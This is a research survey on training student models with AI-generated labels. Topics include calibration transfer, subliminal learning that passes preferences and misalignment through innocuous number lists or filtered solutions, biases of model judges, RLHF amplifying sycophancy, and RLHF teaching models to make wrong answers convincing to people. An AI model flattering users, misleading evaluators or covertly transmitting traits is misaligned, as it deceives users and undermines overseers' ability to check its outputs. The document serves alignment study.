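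A language model's probability for the same event can change with how the question lists the possible outcomes. Qwen3-30B gave payment an average probability of 51% when the question listed three outcomes, and 31% when it combined the two outcomes without payment into one. Students trained on questions with varied lists of options were almost unaffected by this change. Before using a supervisor's probabilities as soft labels, a developer can check them by asking about the same event in several ways.

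The experiment didn't involve a superhuman supervisor or labels from human annotators, and the "true" outcome was a company's decision, which partly reflects company policy. We therefore can't tell from it how large the effect would be if a strong language model replaced human labellers.

### Copying an overconfident supervisor

Soft labels pass on the supervisor's miscalibration as well as its knowledge. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) trained a small language model on the answer probabilities of a larger one, Qwen2.5-7B, for algebra problems with five possible answers. The supervisor was 74.5% confident on average but only 44.7% accurate. Its student was 26.6% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing, but 48% confident, so it was overconfident by about 21 points.

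To reduce this overconfidence, the researchers replaced the supervisor's own answers with those of a probe, a small network trained to predict the true answers from the supervisor's internal activity. The probe was 52% confident and 50.3% accurate. A student trained on its probabilities was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate, which reduced the student's overconfidence to about 6 points. The supervisor's internal activity evidently contained information about the right answers that its stated probabilities didn't reflect.

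However, the probe needs true labels, and a student trained directly on those labels was just as accurate, at 29.3%. The study also compared only average confidence with average accuracy, so a model that is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others can still look calibrated.

Image classifiers can also inherit overconfidence or underconfidence from their supervisors. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) trained a small student on the probabilities of several larger supervisors, using photographs of 100 kinds of object. An overconfident supervisor, with 88.7% confidence and 82.6% accuracy, produced a student with 88.9% confidence and 84.1% accuracy. An underconfident supervisor, with 79.1% confidence and 82.0% accuracy, produced a student with 77.5% confidence and 81.1% accuracy.

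Even so, every one of these students was better calibrated than the same network trained without a supervisor, which was 95.3% confident but 81.1% accurate, with an ECE of 0.142. Training on single correct answers rewards a network for approaching 100% confidence on every training image, and it remains highly confident on new images, including those it gets wrong. A student trained on the best supervisor's probabilities had an ECE of 0.040, or 0.020 with mixup, which trains the student on blends of two images. A well-calibrated supervisor's soft labels can therefore give a student more trustworthy confidence than single-answer true labels do.

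Medina and colleagues also softened the probabilities during training by raising the distillation temperature from 2 to 10. This halved the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.032 to 0.016 for the student of a slightly overconfident supervisor, with little loss of accuracy, but raised it from 0.036 to 0.067 for the student of the underconfident supervisor. Developers therefore need at least some true answers to tell whether the error is overconfidence or underconfidence before they choose a remedy.

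### A supervisor that has extra information

A supervisor's confidence can be justified for the supervisor but wrong for the student when the supervisor sees information that the student won't have once it is in use. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *The Illusion of Certainty*. The supervisor and the student were the same language model, but the supervisor also received a demonstration, feedback or a correct solution for each question.

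The student writes an answer followed by a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85". The supervisor, which has seen the solution, then assigns a probability to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the supervisor's. This teaches the student to reason better, but it also teaches the student to be as confident as a model that has seen the solution.

Let μ(x) be the chance that the student answers question x correctly on its own, which is the confidence it should give. Let μ′(x, z) be the chance of success for a model that also has the extra information z. Developers choose information that helps, so μ′(x, z) is on average higher than μ(x), and the student learns a target that is too high. If z were of random quality, it would raise the chance on some questions and lower it on others, and the student could learn the correct average.

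The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, when the extra information was a demonstration. The last row shows the researchers' remedy.

| Version | Science: accuracy | Science: confidence | Science: ECE | Tool use: accuracy | Tool use: confidence | Tool use: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 |
| Ordinary training | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.321 |
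| Confidence replaced | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.228 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the student was still badly overconfident after ordinary training, but less so than before. They describe this training as making overconfidence worse. Confidence did rise, but on the science questions accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed from 58.7 points to 48.1. The gap narrowed in all eight of their comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two training methods.

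In some cases, training made the student's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the tool-use task, the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 8.5%, because the student gave nearly every answer the same confidence. On the science questions, this figure rose.

The remedy is for the student to keep learning reasoning from the supervisor but learn confidence from how often its own answers are right. For each question, the student writes several answers without the extra information (eight were enough), and a program checks how many are right. If three out of eight are right, the confidence target is 0.375. The researchers replace the confidence statement with this number in both the student's text and the supervisor's extra information, then train as before.

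This lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy, but the student still wasn't well calibrated. On the science questions, it became underconfident by about 12 points. On tool use, its average confidence was within one point of its accuracy, but its ECE was still 0.228, which means large errors in both directions must have cancelled out.

An alternative is to penalise bad confidence statements during reinforcement learning. Two methods that do this reached accuracies of 65.8% and 61.6% on the science questions, compared with 74.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Replacing the confidence target in a second version of the distillation method gave 80.3%, compared with 80.6% without the replacement, but lowered the expected calibration error on that task only from 0.157 to 0.141.

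A superhuman supervisor will often have extra information in a less obvious form. It may search the web, run code or reason for a long time before it labels an item, while the student has to answer at once. Human experts with a reference library would have the same advantage. Replacing the confidence target should help in these cases too, but it requires a reliable way to check the student's answers. If the supervisor does the checking, the student learns to predict how often the supervisor would agree with it, including when the supervisor is wrong.

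### A student less able than its supervisor

The student's confidence can also be too high when both models have the same information but the student is worse at using it. Suppose a supervisor solves 90% of a certain kind of problem and correctly states 90% confidence. A smaller student may learn to state 90% confidence too but solve only 60% of the problems.

Lin and colleagues call the resulting error the calibration-transfer gap. They define it for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, where a separate estimator predicts the chance of success from the steps so far. An estimator that is calibrated on the supervisor's attempts may be too optimistic about the student's, because the student fails from positions the supervisor could have recovered from. Small mistakes also lead the student into situations the supervisor rarely reached. In their survey, they found no study that had measured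 this gap over whole tasks.

The problem is less severe when the student learns probabilities for the possible answers instead of statements about its own reliability. In Sudjianto and Burakov's probit model, a forecaster with limited inputs does best by treating the missing information as extra noise, which pulls its probabilities towards 50%. A less able student can therefore be calibrated if it learns to be less certain than its supervisor.

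In Medina and colleagues' results, the student's confidence fell roughly in line with its accuracy. Their best supervisor was 92.2% accurate and 91.9% confident, while its much smaller student was 86.3% accurate and 87.5% confident. The student's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.020, which is low but higher than the supervisor's 0.005. Students aren't always this well calibrated. On a harder task with 1,000 kinds of object, a student was more accurate than its poorly calibrated supervisor but had a higher ECE (0.194 compared with 0.152).

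### What disappears with human disagreement

People may disagree about a label because some of them made a mistake or because the item is ambiguous. A single supervising model that gives one answer per item removes both kinds of disagreement from the training data. Removing the mistakes helps the student, but without any sign of the ambiguity, it becomes confident about questions that have no clear answer.

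*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* measured what human disagreement adds to training labels. The researchers recruited 480 people to label images of digits by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Each image received about six sets of answers. The researchers then trained small networks on the full distribution of human answers, on only the human majority label, or on the labels that came with the images. For one dataset of deliberately ambiguous images, a model had produced those original labels.

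Comparing the full distribution of human labels with the majority label isolates the value of disagreement, because both come from the same people and have the same most likely answer. On images that people disagreed about, one network matched the human majority 65.1% of the time after training on the full distribution, 60.7% after training on majority labels, and 56.3% after training on the model's labels.

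The networks differed even more in their uncertainty. On disputed training images, they gave their training label an average probability of 61% when trained on full human distributions, 73% on majority labels and 82% on the model's labels. For one network, the correlation between its confidence and the share of people who were unsure about an image was −0.72 with full distributions, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with the model's labels. When trained on the model's labels, that network was hardly any less confident on images that people found difficult.

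Those tests favour students trained on human labels, because they also use human answers as the standard. The study's ordinary handwritten digits allow a more independent test, since the original label records which digit the writer meant. On digits that annotators disagreed about, students trained on the full distribution of human labels identified the intended digit more often than students trained on majority labels, by between 0.9 and 3.9 points in three types of network. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but they suggest that disagreement contains information about the correct answer as well as about the annotators.

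How much a developer loses by discarding that information depends on why people disagree. If half of a group of doctors misread a scan that a biopsy can settle, their disagreement reflects the limits of their skill, and a superhuman supervisor may be right to be 99% confident in its answer. If a handwritten mark could equally be a 4 or a 9, more skill won't resolve it, and the supervisor would be wrong to give either digit 99%. Lin and colleagues note that an AI system should respond differently in the two cases, looking up a fact it doesn't know but asking the user what an ambiguous request means. A single confidence figure doesn't show which response is needed.

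Asking the supervising model for probabilities instead of single answers may not be enough to make the student's confidence trustworthy. The model-made labels for the ambiguous digits came from a classifier's probabilities and still didn't track human uncertainty. That classifier was an ordinary digit recogniser, though, and a current language model might predict human disagreement much better. The study also covered only digits and small networks.

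A developer could keep some of the benefit by using the model for most labels and paying several people to label the items most likely to be ambiguous. The digit study got its results with about six annotators per image, while earlier work had used about 50. Human disagreement can reveal questions on which the supervisor's consistency isn't enough to justify near-certainty, but it can't identify every item on which the supervisor's confidence is wrong, because people may all agree on a mistake.

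## Habits that pass from supervisor to student without appearing in the labels

A careful check of the training data could find the wrong answers a student copies, but a student can also acquire its supervisor's preferences or general disposition from data that never mention them and contain no mistakes. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named this effect. Nature published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

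### Number lists from a model that loves owls

The researchers used two copies of one language model. They told the first copy, the supervisor, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. A program discarded every reply that wasn't just a list of numbers in the required format. The researchers then fine-tuned the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists without telling it anything about owls, and asked it in many ways to name its favourite animal.

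*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a Nature Asia press release about the study, reports that in tests with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students named their supervisor's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose supervisor had no favourite. Both groups had learned from number lists, so training on numbers alone can't explain the difference.

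Misalignment, a general tendency to give harmful answers, passed to students in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another experiment, a misaligned supervisor wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only harmless-looking solutions with the right answer. Students of well-behaved supervisors did not become misaligned, but this supervisor's student still did, so checking the labels against ground truth would not have prevented the transfer.

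The researchers also searched the data for signs of the traits by reading many examples themselves and by asking language models to identify the traits, but neither method worked reliably.

### Why the starting weights matter

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the supervisor and student began with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the supervisor's outputs moves the student towards the supervisor. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the argument, which runs as follows:

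1. Both models start with weights θ. Acquiring a trait changes the supervisor's weights by Δ.
2. This change also slightly alters the supervisor's outputs on unrelated tasks. If Δ is small, the outputs change by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight.
3. The student is still at θ, so its outputs differ from the supervisor's by the same JΔ. A training step that reduces this gap changes the student's weights by a small multiple of JᵀJΔ.
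4. The student's movement in the direction of Δ is proportional to Δ·JᵀJΔ, which equals |JΔ|². A square can't be negative, and this one is above zero whenever the trait has affected the outputs at all.

An invented example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. The strength of its preference for owls is a, and its output on a number task is a + 2b. Training the supervisor to prefer owls raises its a to 1, which also raises its number output from 0 to 1. A student that starts from the same weights and is trained only to match this output changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output, and ends at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. It has acquired a fifth of the supervisor's preference for owls without any training on owls.

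In a different model, the number output might be −a + 2b. Training that student to match the same output would move it to a = −0.2 and b = 0.4, and its preference for owls would fall slightly. The supervisor's outputs pass on its preference only to a student whose weights have the same roles.

The effect also occurs in small image classifiers. Cloud and colleagues used a network with ten outputs for the ten digits and a few extra outputs with no task. They trained the supervisor to classify handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the supervisor's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student could then classify handwritten digits, although it had never seen one in training.

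Shared starting weights make transfer possible but don't guarantee it. Zhang and Chen point out that the theorem covers only the first small training step, and that later steps may go in other directions, especially if the supervisor has moved far from the shared starting point. The relevant change in the supervisor also has to show up in the student's training data. In one of their tests, the supervisor read digits correctly but had learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, and the student learned only from the supervisor's outputs on digits. In a very narrow network, the student made this mistake about 40% as often as its supervisor, but in two convolutional networks, a common design for images, it hardly ever did.

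The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, where the supervisor had different instructions but unchanged weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) help explain this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that such an instruction shifts a model's internal activity in a consistent direction, and that the student learns a similar shift from the number lists. When they cancelled the shift in the supervisor while it wrote the lists, its students acquired almost none of the preference.

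The link between owls and particular numbers seems to be largely an accident of the weights. If it came from meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, random noise in the weights should weaken it. But when Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same noise to supervisor and student, the effect became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times in another. Models with different weights would have different accidental links.

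### When the effect is strong and when it is weak

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a popular training method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It also reports that the effect weakens or disappears when the model's standing instructions differ between training and testing.

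Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the amount of data also matters. They trained students on number lists from a supervisor with a preference for cats. With about 25,800 lists, a student named cats as its favourite 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87% of the time when training could change only the smallest set of added weights. With 500,000 lists, both methods passed on the preference strongly, so the effect doesn't depend on limiting training to added weights. Repeating a small dataset many times had much less effect than adding new lists. A test on a small sample could therefore miss an effect that appears at full scale.

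A test for one specific trait could miss a related one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each supervisor one of 30 traits, such as a favourite colour, and measured how much the student's preference for each of the 30 grew. In 75% of cases, a trait other than the supervisor's grew most. For example, a supervisor that loved emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald. The supervisor's own trait grew most in the other 25%, far more than the 3% expected by chance.

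Skills can also pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a supervisor that had learned to count letters with 95% accuracy answered ordinary instructions. A student built on the same model learned from these answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose by about 32 points to 60%. Lecture notes from MIT suggest that subliminal effects mostly amplify tendencies the student already has, without adding new information. That could be true even of letter counting, since the student could already count some letters correctly.

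### Supervisors built on a different model

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, copies of GPT-4.1 nano picked up preferences from another version of the model when trained on number lists it had generated, but Qwen2.5, a model from another developer, did not. Transfer also failed between most of the GPT models they tried. It worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same base model, the pretrained model that developers adapt into more specialised versions.

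The letter-counting skill didn't transfer between different base models either. A Nemotron student with a supervisor built on a different base model reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a student whose supervisor had no special training in counting.

With enough data, a habit can pass weakly between different model families. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student and a Qwen student on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen supervisor that favoured cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named cats in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

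Habits pass between model families more easily through ordinary text, probably because it contains hints that any reader could learn from. Feng and colleagues examined everyday answers from a supervisor that favoured Catholicism, after other researchers had removed all recognisable references to it. About one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When a stronger model filtered a new version of the dataset, students trained on it named Catholicism about half as often, although this was a single run. A student doesn't need to share weights with its supervisor to learn from such hints, and a human writer could leave them too.

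### A supervisor that only gives scores

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a supervisor can pass on a preference when it only judges the student's outputs and the student never reads anything it wrote. The experiment used two small students, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers. A judge built on the same base model, but with a preference for one animal, scored each list by how likely the judge would have been to write it. Training then made the student more likely to write lists like those that scored above the average for the eight.

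This kind of training can change a student's preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite animal. To isolate the judge's influence, Kim and Choi trained students in pairs with the same starting weights and prompts. For example, one student's judge preferred sloths and the other's preferred lemurs. Transfer is then half the difference between the two students' changes in preference for sloths over lemurs.

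The researchers ran 48 separate experiments, one for each combination of two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two experiments because too few of the student's lists followed the rules. They found transfer in 17 of the other 46, at a false-discovery rate of 5%, which means that about one such finding in 20 should be false. In all 17, the student moved toward the judge's preference.

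The effects were very small. In a typical established case, the odds of naming one animal rather than the other differed by about 6% between the paired students. Kim and Choi also let students from 12 of the cells answer freely. In two cells, the students' choices shifted in the judge's direction by less than one percentage point, and neither shift was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

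A further test showed that the judges' preferences caused the transfer. In two cells, the researchers replaced each judge's scores with the average of the two judges' scores. The students changed about as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared.

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages:

- Emission: the trait affects the judge's scores. In every cell with invented words, judges favoured words that shared letters with their animal's name.
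- Absorption: the lists that the judge favours because of its trait are also the ones that, when rewarded, push the student towards that trait.
- Transfer: these pushes add up during training and change the student's preference.
- Behaviour: the changed preference affects the answers the student actually gives.

The part of absorption that several versions of a judge with the same preference have in common predicts transfer, while the strength of emission doesn't. Across 35 cells, this shared part had a correlation of 0.49 with transfer, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Developers could measure it before training, but it doesn't reliably predict the outcome of a single run.

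Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 cells where the judge came from the other model family. Absorption also helps to explain this result. Emission was still present in 45 of the cells, but the trait made these judges favour different lists from the ones the student's own base model would have favoured. Kim and Choi also found no transfer with larger judges, even when the judge belonged to the student's own family.

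The tests across families could have missed a small effect, because they used only eight pairs of students per cell, while every established result was based on at least 16. When the researchers pooled all the cells, though, transfer was clearly stronger from judges that shared the student's base model than from judges in the other family.

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. They found transfer at the end of training in six of 12 conditions, but in two of these, training had pushed the student away from the judge's preference. Where students' choices between answers shifted, the estimated change was at most one percentage point.

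In practice, most judges grade an answer or choose the better of two, rather than giving an exact probability. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) trained a student only on which number lists a judge with the same base model preferred. They found uneven shifts towards the judge's favourite animal.

### What changes when a model replaces people

Human labellers share no weights with the student, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A person who loves owls might choose slightly different numbers from someone who doesn't, but the student has no matching link from those numbers to owls. Replacing people with a model therefore creates a new way for unwanted habits to reach the student, chiefly when the supervisor and student have the same base model. This is an inference from the theorem's condition and the weak transfer between different models,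 because none of these experiments included human supervisors.

The form of the labels limits how much of a supervisor's habits can pass to the student. If each question has one right answer and every label is correct, a person and a model supply identical labels, so the labels can't contain any trace of their source. A hidden trait can affect only mistakes and choices that correctness doesn't settle, such as the wording of a solution, the choice between two equally good replies or the exact probabilities in a soft label. Demonstrations and soft labels can therefore transmit much more of a hidden trait than single answers can.

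A student can pick up a model's habits even from human labels if the model decides which labels to keep. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes students that became more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree with users) after learning from comparisons that a model had selected from an existing preference dataset. The student and the selecting model don't always need to share a base model for such effects to occur. Feng and colleagues transmitted a liking for owls through selected comparisons from existing datasets, including some based on people's votes. In both studies the researchers selected the data specifically to transmit a trait, and the sycophancy experiment kept only 25,000 of 740,000 comparisons, so ordinary filtering for quality might have a much weaker effect or none.

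When a developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on labels from another copy, the two models clearly meet the condition of a shared base. A successor pretrained from scratch has different starting weights, even if it has the same product name, so we should expect hidden traits to transfer to it much more weakly. The choice of model family therefore matters more for hidden traits than for shared wrong answers.

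## Tasks where human judgement is the standard

The blog experiment had a true answer that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, because the bloggers had reported their own gender. When people choose the better of two chatbot replies, nothing outside human judgement makes the choice right or wrong. Whether a model can be "stronger than humans" at such a task depends on what the label is meant to capture:

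- what one annotator says
- what a majority of annotators say
- what people would endorse on reflection, with enough time and the relevant facts

Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan that contains a fatal mistake. Reply A praises the plan and reply B points out the mistake. One annotator picks A after half a minute, and so do 60 of 100 others, but most of them would pick B after studying the figures for an hour. The correct label is A if the target is the one annotator's quick choice or the majority's quick choice, and B if the target is the choice most annotators would make after studying the figures.

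### Predicting what most people say

A model can easily beat a single annotator at predicting the majority view, even though annotators are the best authorities on their own opinions. If 70% of people share the majority view on every pair of replies, one person agrees with the majority 70% of the time on average, while a model that always identifies the majority view is right every time. The model only has to ignore individual differences in taste, which doesn't require better taste than anyone else's.

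In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate certain behaviour is in certain places, such as crying on a bus, on a scale from 0 to 9. They then asked models to estimate the average rating for each combination of behaviour and place. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Three newer models came closer than at least 98% of participants.

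The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average rating while people gave their own. Someone who thinks it is fine to cry on a bus isn't wrong about their own opinion, even if most people disagree. The researchers argue that such a rating is an estimate of a shared norm, which is plausible for manners but less so for taste in chatbot replies.

The models also made some of the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4, perhaps because people were thinking of hymns and prayers. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Errors like these don't average out the way individual differences in taste do when a student learns from many people's labels. A model can therefore predict the majority better than any one annotator and still produce a worse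 student than a large group of annotators would.

### Could a model know what people would endorse on reflection?

A model that predicted the majority's judgements perfectly would label the flattering reply to the business plan as the better one. Its accuracy does not make its labels a reliable guide to what people would endorse on reflection, because it predicts hasty judgements as accurately as careful ones.

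People disagree about whether a model could know the reflective answer better than humans do. According to ideal-advisor theories in philosophy, what is good for a person is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want for them. An outsider can sometimes judge this better than the person can. For example, an experienced surgeon may know that a patient will regret an operation the patient now wants. A model with more facts that has learned from many accounts of people changing their minds could in principle do the same for annotators. Researchers could test part of this claim by giving annotators the missing facts and plenty of time, then checking whether their labels move towards the model's.

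Critics reply that reflection may not lead to a single answer. If people reach different conclusions depending on which argument they hear first, there may be no right answer for the model to predict. The proposed test also has a weakness, because annotators who get their facts from the model may simply be persuaded by it. Other critics accept that there is an answer but deny that predicting it gives the model any authority, just as correctly predicting that a patient would agree to surgery doesn't replace the patient's consent.

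The critics' case is weakest where people disagree because some of them have missed a fact. Nearly everyone who sees the mistake in the business plan will agree that it matters, so a model that finds it first has a real advantage. But if two replies differ in how they balance honesty against kindness, careful people may keep disagreeing, and a single "correct" label would hide that.

### Preference labels, poems and an assistant

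Wen and colleagues tested preference labels on Alpaca, a set of requests with two chatbot replies each. Their student, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, learned from 2,048 pairs to choose the more helpful and harmless reply. They tested it on 933 pairs, where the correct choice was decided by a majority vote of four people.

The student matched the majority on 65.5% of the test pairs when trained on one human label per pair, 65.2% when trained on GPT-4o's labels and 68.0% when trained on its own. Switching from human labels to GPT-4o's (M − H) changed the result by −0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. This is a fairer test of replacing human labellers than the blog experiment, because the human and model arms had the same number of labels in the same form. The researchers suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may limit its ability to judge helpfulness.

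These scores look low partly because a vote of four people is a noisy standard. Suppose again that 70% of people share the majority view on each pair, and that a coin toss settles ties. A model that always predicted the majority view of the whole population would match the four-person vote only 78% of the time, and a fifth person would match it 61% of the time. The student's own labels may have done best because they reflected less individual taste than labels from single people. Human labels might have caught up with more data, since self-labelling mostly did not improve with larger datasets in the follow-up by Shrivastava and colleagues.

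In the poem task, the researchers arbitrarily preferred whichever poem mentioned the sun. Self-labelling did no better than chance because the student knew only that it had to pick the better poem. A more capable model would presumably fail too, because knowing more about poetry wouldn't help it guess an arbitrary preference. The person who holds the preference has to supply at least a few labels.

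The researchers' largest experiment, which compared two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, also used preference labels. They trained each reward model on 5,000 pairs of replies, labelled for which was more helpful, harmless and honest, and then used it to train an assistant over 250,000 practice episodes. The assistant trained without human labels matched the other on average, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

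The reward model for Claude 4 Opus did the scoring. If it overrates the same qualities as the self-labelled reward model, the comparison was biased towards the assistant trained without human labels. When the two reward models were tested directly on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average. It reached 66% on two especially hard parts of the benchmark, where most of the other reward models were close to guessing. With Claude 4 Sonnet, self-labelling did better than human labels only when there were far fewer human labels (512). With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, self-labelling did slightly better even against 5,000 human labels.

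### Model feedback compared with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback originally relied on people to compare a model's outputs. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method based on written principles, used a model to make the comparisons for harmlessness. Researchers soon found that model judges often agree with people but also have biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study which showed that these judges favour longer answers, answers from models like themselves, and whichever answer comes first.

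*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that preference pairs checked by people improved a reward model more than pairs checked by language models alone, but only when the people had help. The study added new pairs to the training data of an existing reward model and measured its average score on several benchmarks. The score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone had checked the new pairs, and by 2.3 points when people had.

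In a separate test, the researchers varied what the human annotators could use. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised the score by 0.4 points, which may not be a real gain, because differences between the sets of pairs could account for up to 0.6 points. Annotators given a language model's notes on what a good reply to each request should contain raised it by 1.1 points, and those who could use search engines and leading language models to check facts and code raised it by 3.2. The best labels came from people and models together, with a person making the final decision. Of the three conditions, this one was also the closest to considered judgement.

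Newer results are mixed. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labelled preference data with a classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. Four people then compared models trained on these labels with models trained on 50,000 original labels. They preferred the models trained on the classifier's labels under one training method and those trained on the original labels under another. The training method can therefore determine which labels appear better.

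### Correcting a model's preferences with human labels

A developer doesn't have to choose between many biased model labels and a few human ones. Xia and colleagues use the human labels to measure the model's bias and then subtract it. The model labels a large set of pairs, and it also labels the smaller set that people have labelled. Training then minimises a corrected loss:

corrected loss = average loss on the model-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with the model's label − loss with the human label)

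The second average covers only the pairs with both labels. The replies in the two sets may come from different sources, so the weight w is larger for pairs that are typical of the large set.

The same idea applies to a simple percentage. Suppose a model prefers the longer reply in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs of the same kind, the model prefers the longer reply 72% of the time and people prefer it 58% of the time. The model's estimated bias is 14 points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 70 − 14, or 56%.

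The correction works best if people and the model usually agree. If they disagree on 20% of the 500 pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.0 points, slightly lower than the 2.2 points from the human labels alone. If they disagree on 37%, the standard error rises to 2.7 points, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone.

Xia and colleagues tested the method with three judges, each of which they had given a known bias. The film-review judge favoured the first answer, the summary judge favoured longer answers, and the dialogue judge favoured answers it would have been likely to generate. About a fifth of the training pairs had reliable labels. The table shows how often each student's output beat a standard comparison text.

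| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | Reliable labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between the first and last columns. However, the "reliable" labels also came from models (a sentiment classifier for the reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two tasks), and the same models scored the results. When a GPT model not used in training judged the summaries and dialogues, the gains were smaller, and the gain for dialogue was within the margin of error. The experiment shows that the method can correct one model's preferences towards another's. This makes the method promising for human labels, but the experiment didn't test it on them.

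Even with perfect human data, the method can only move the student towards the annotators' judgements, so if they preferred replies that flattered the user, the correction will teach the student to flatter.

### How reinforcement learning magnifies a bias

A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the student. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this effect for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user even when the user is wrong. In the standard setup, reinforcement learning raises the student's reward but penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result is:

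new probability of a reply = original probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is the strength of the optimisation, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the student originally agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Annotators comparing the two kinds of reply choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. Under the usual assumption about how rewards relate to choices, a 55% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If all replies of the same kind earn the same reward, the formula gives:

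| Strength of optimisation, β | Student agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The annotators were almost evenly divided, but the student ends up agreeing nearly every time because optimisation keeps moving it towards higher reward, however small the difference.

Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when replies that show it have a higher average value of exp(β × reward) than those that don't, where β is the strength of optimisation. Under weak optimisation, this means comparing average rewards. Under strong optimisation, a few replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the others. Sycophancy can then increase even if the reward model gives corrections higher rewards on average. The same mathematics applies whether the bias came from people or from a model.

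In their experiments, agreement often earned a higher reward, and this difference changed the student's behaviour in every setup. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

### Training on human approval

People seem to favour replies that match the user's views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data in which raters were more likely to choose such replies.

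Training on human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models trained on human judgements. For the programs, they based the reward on a couple of simple tests, to imitate how people check code. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes for each program.

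| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

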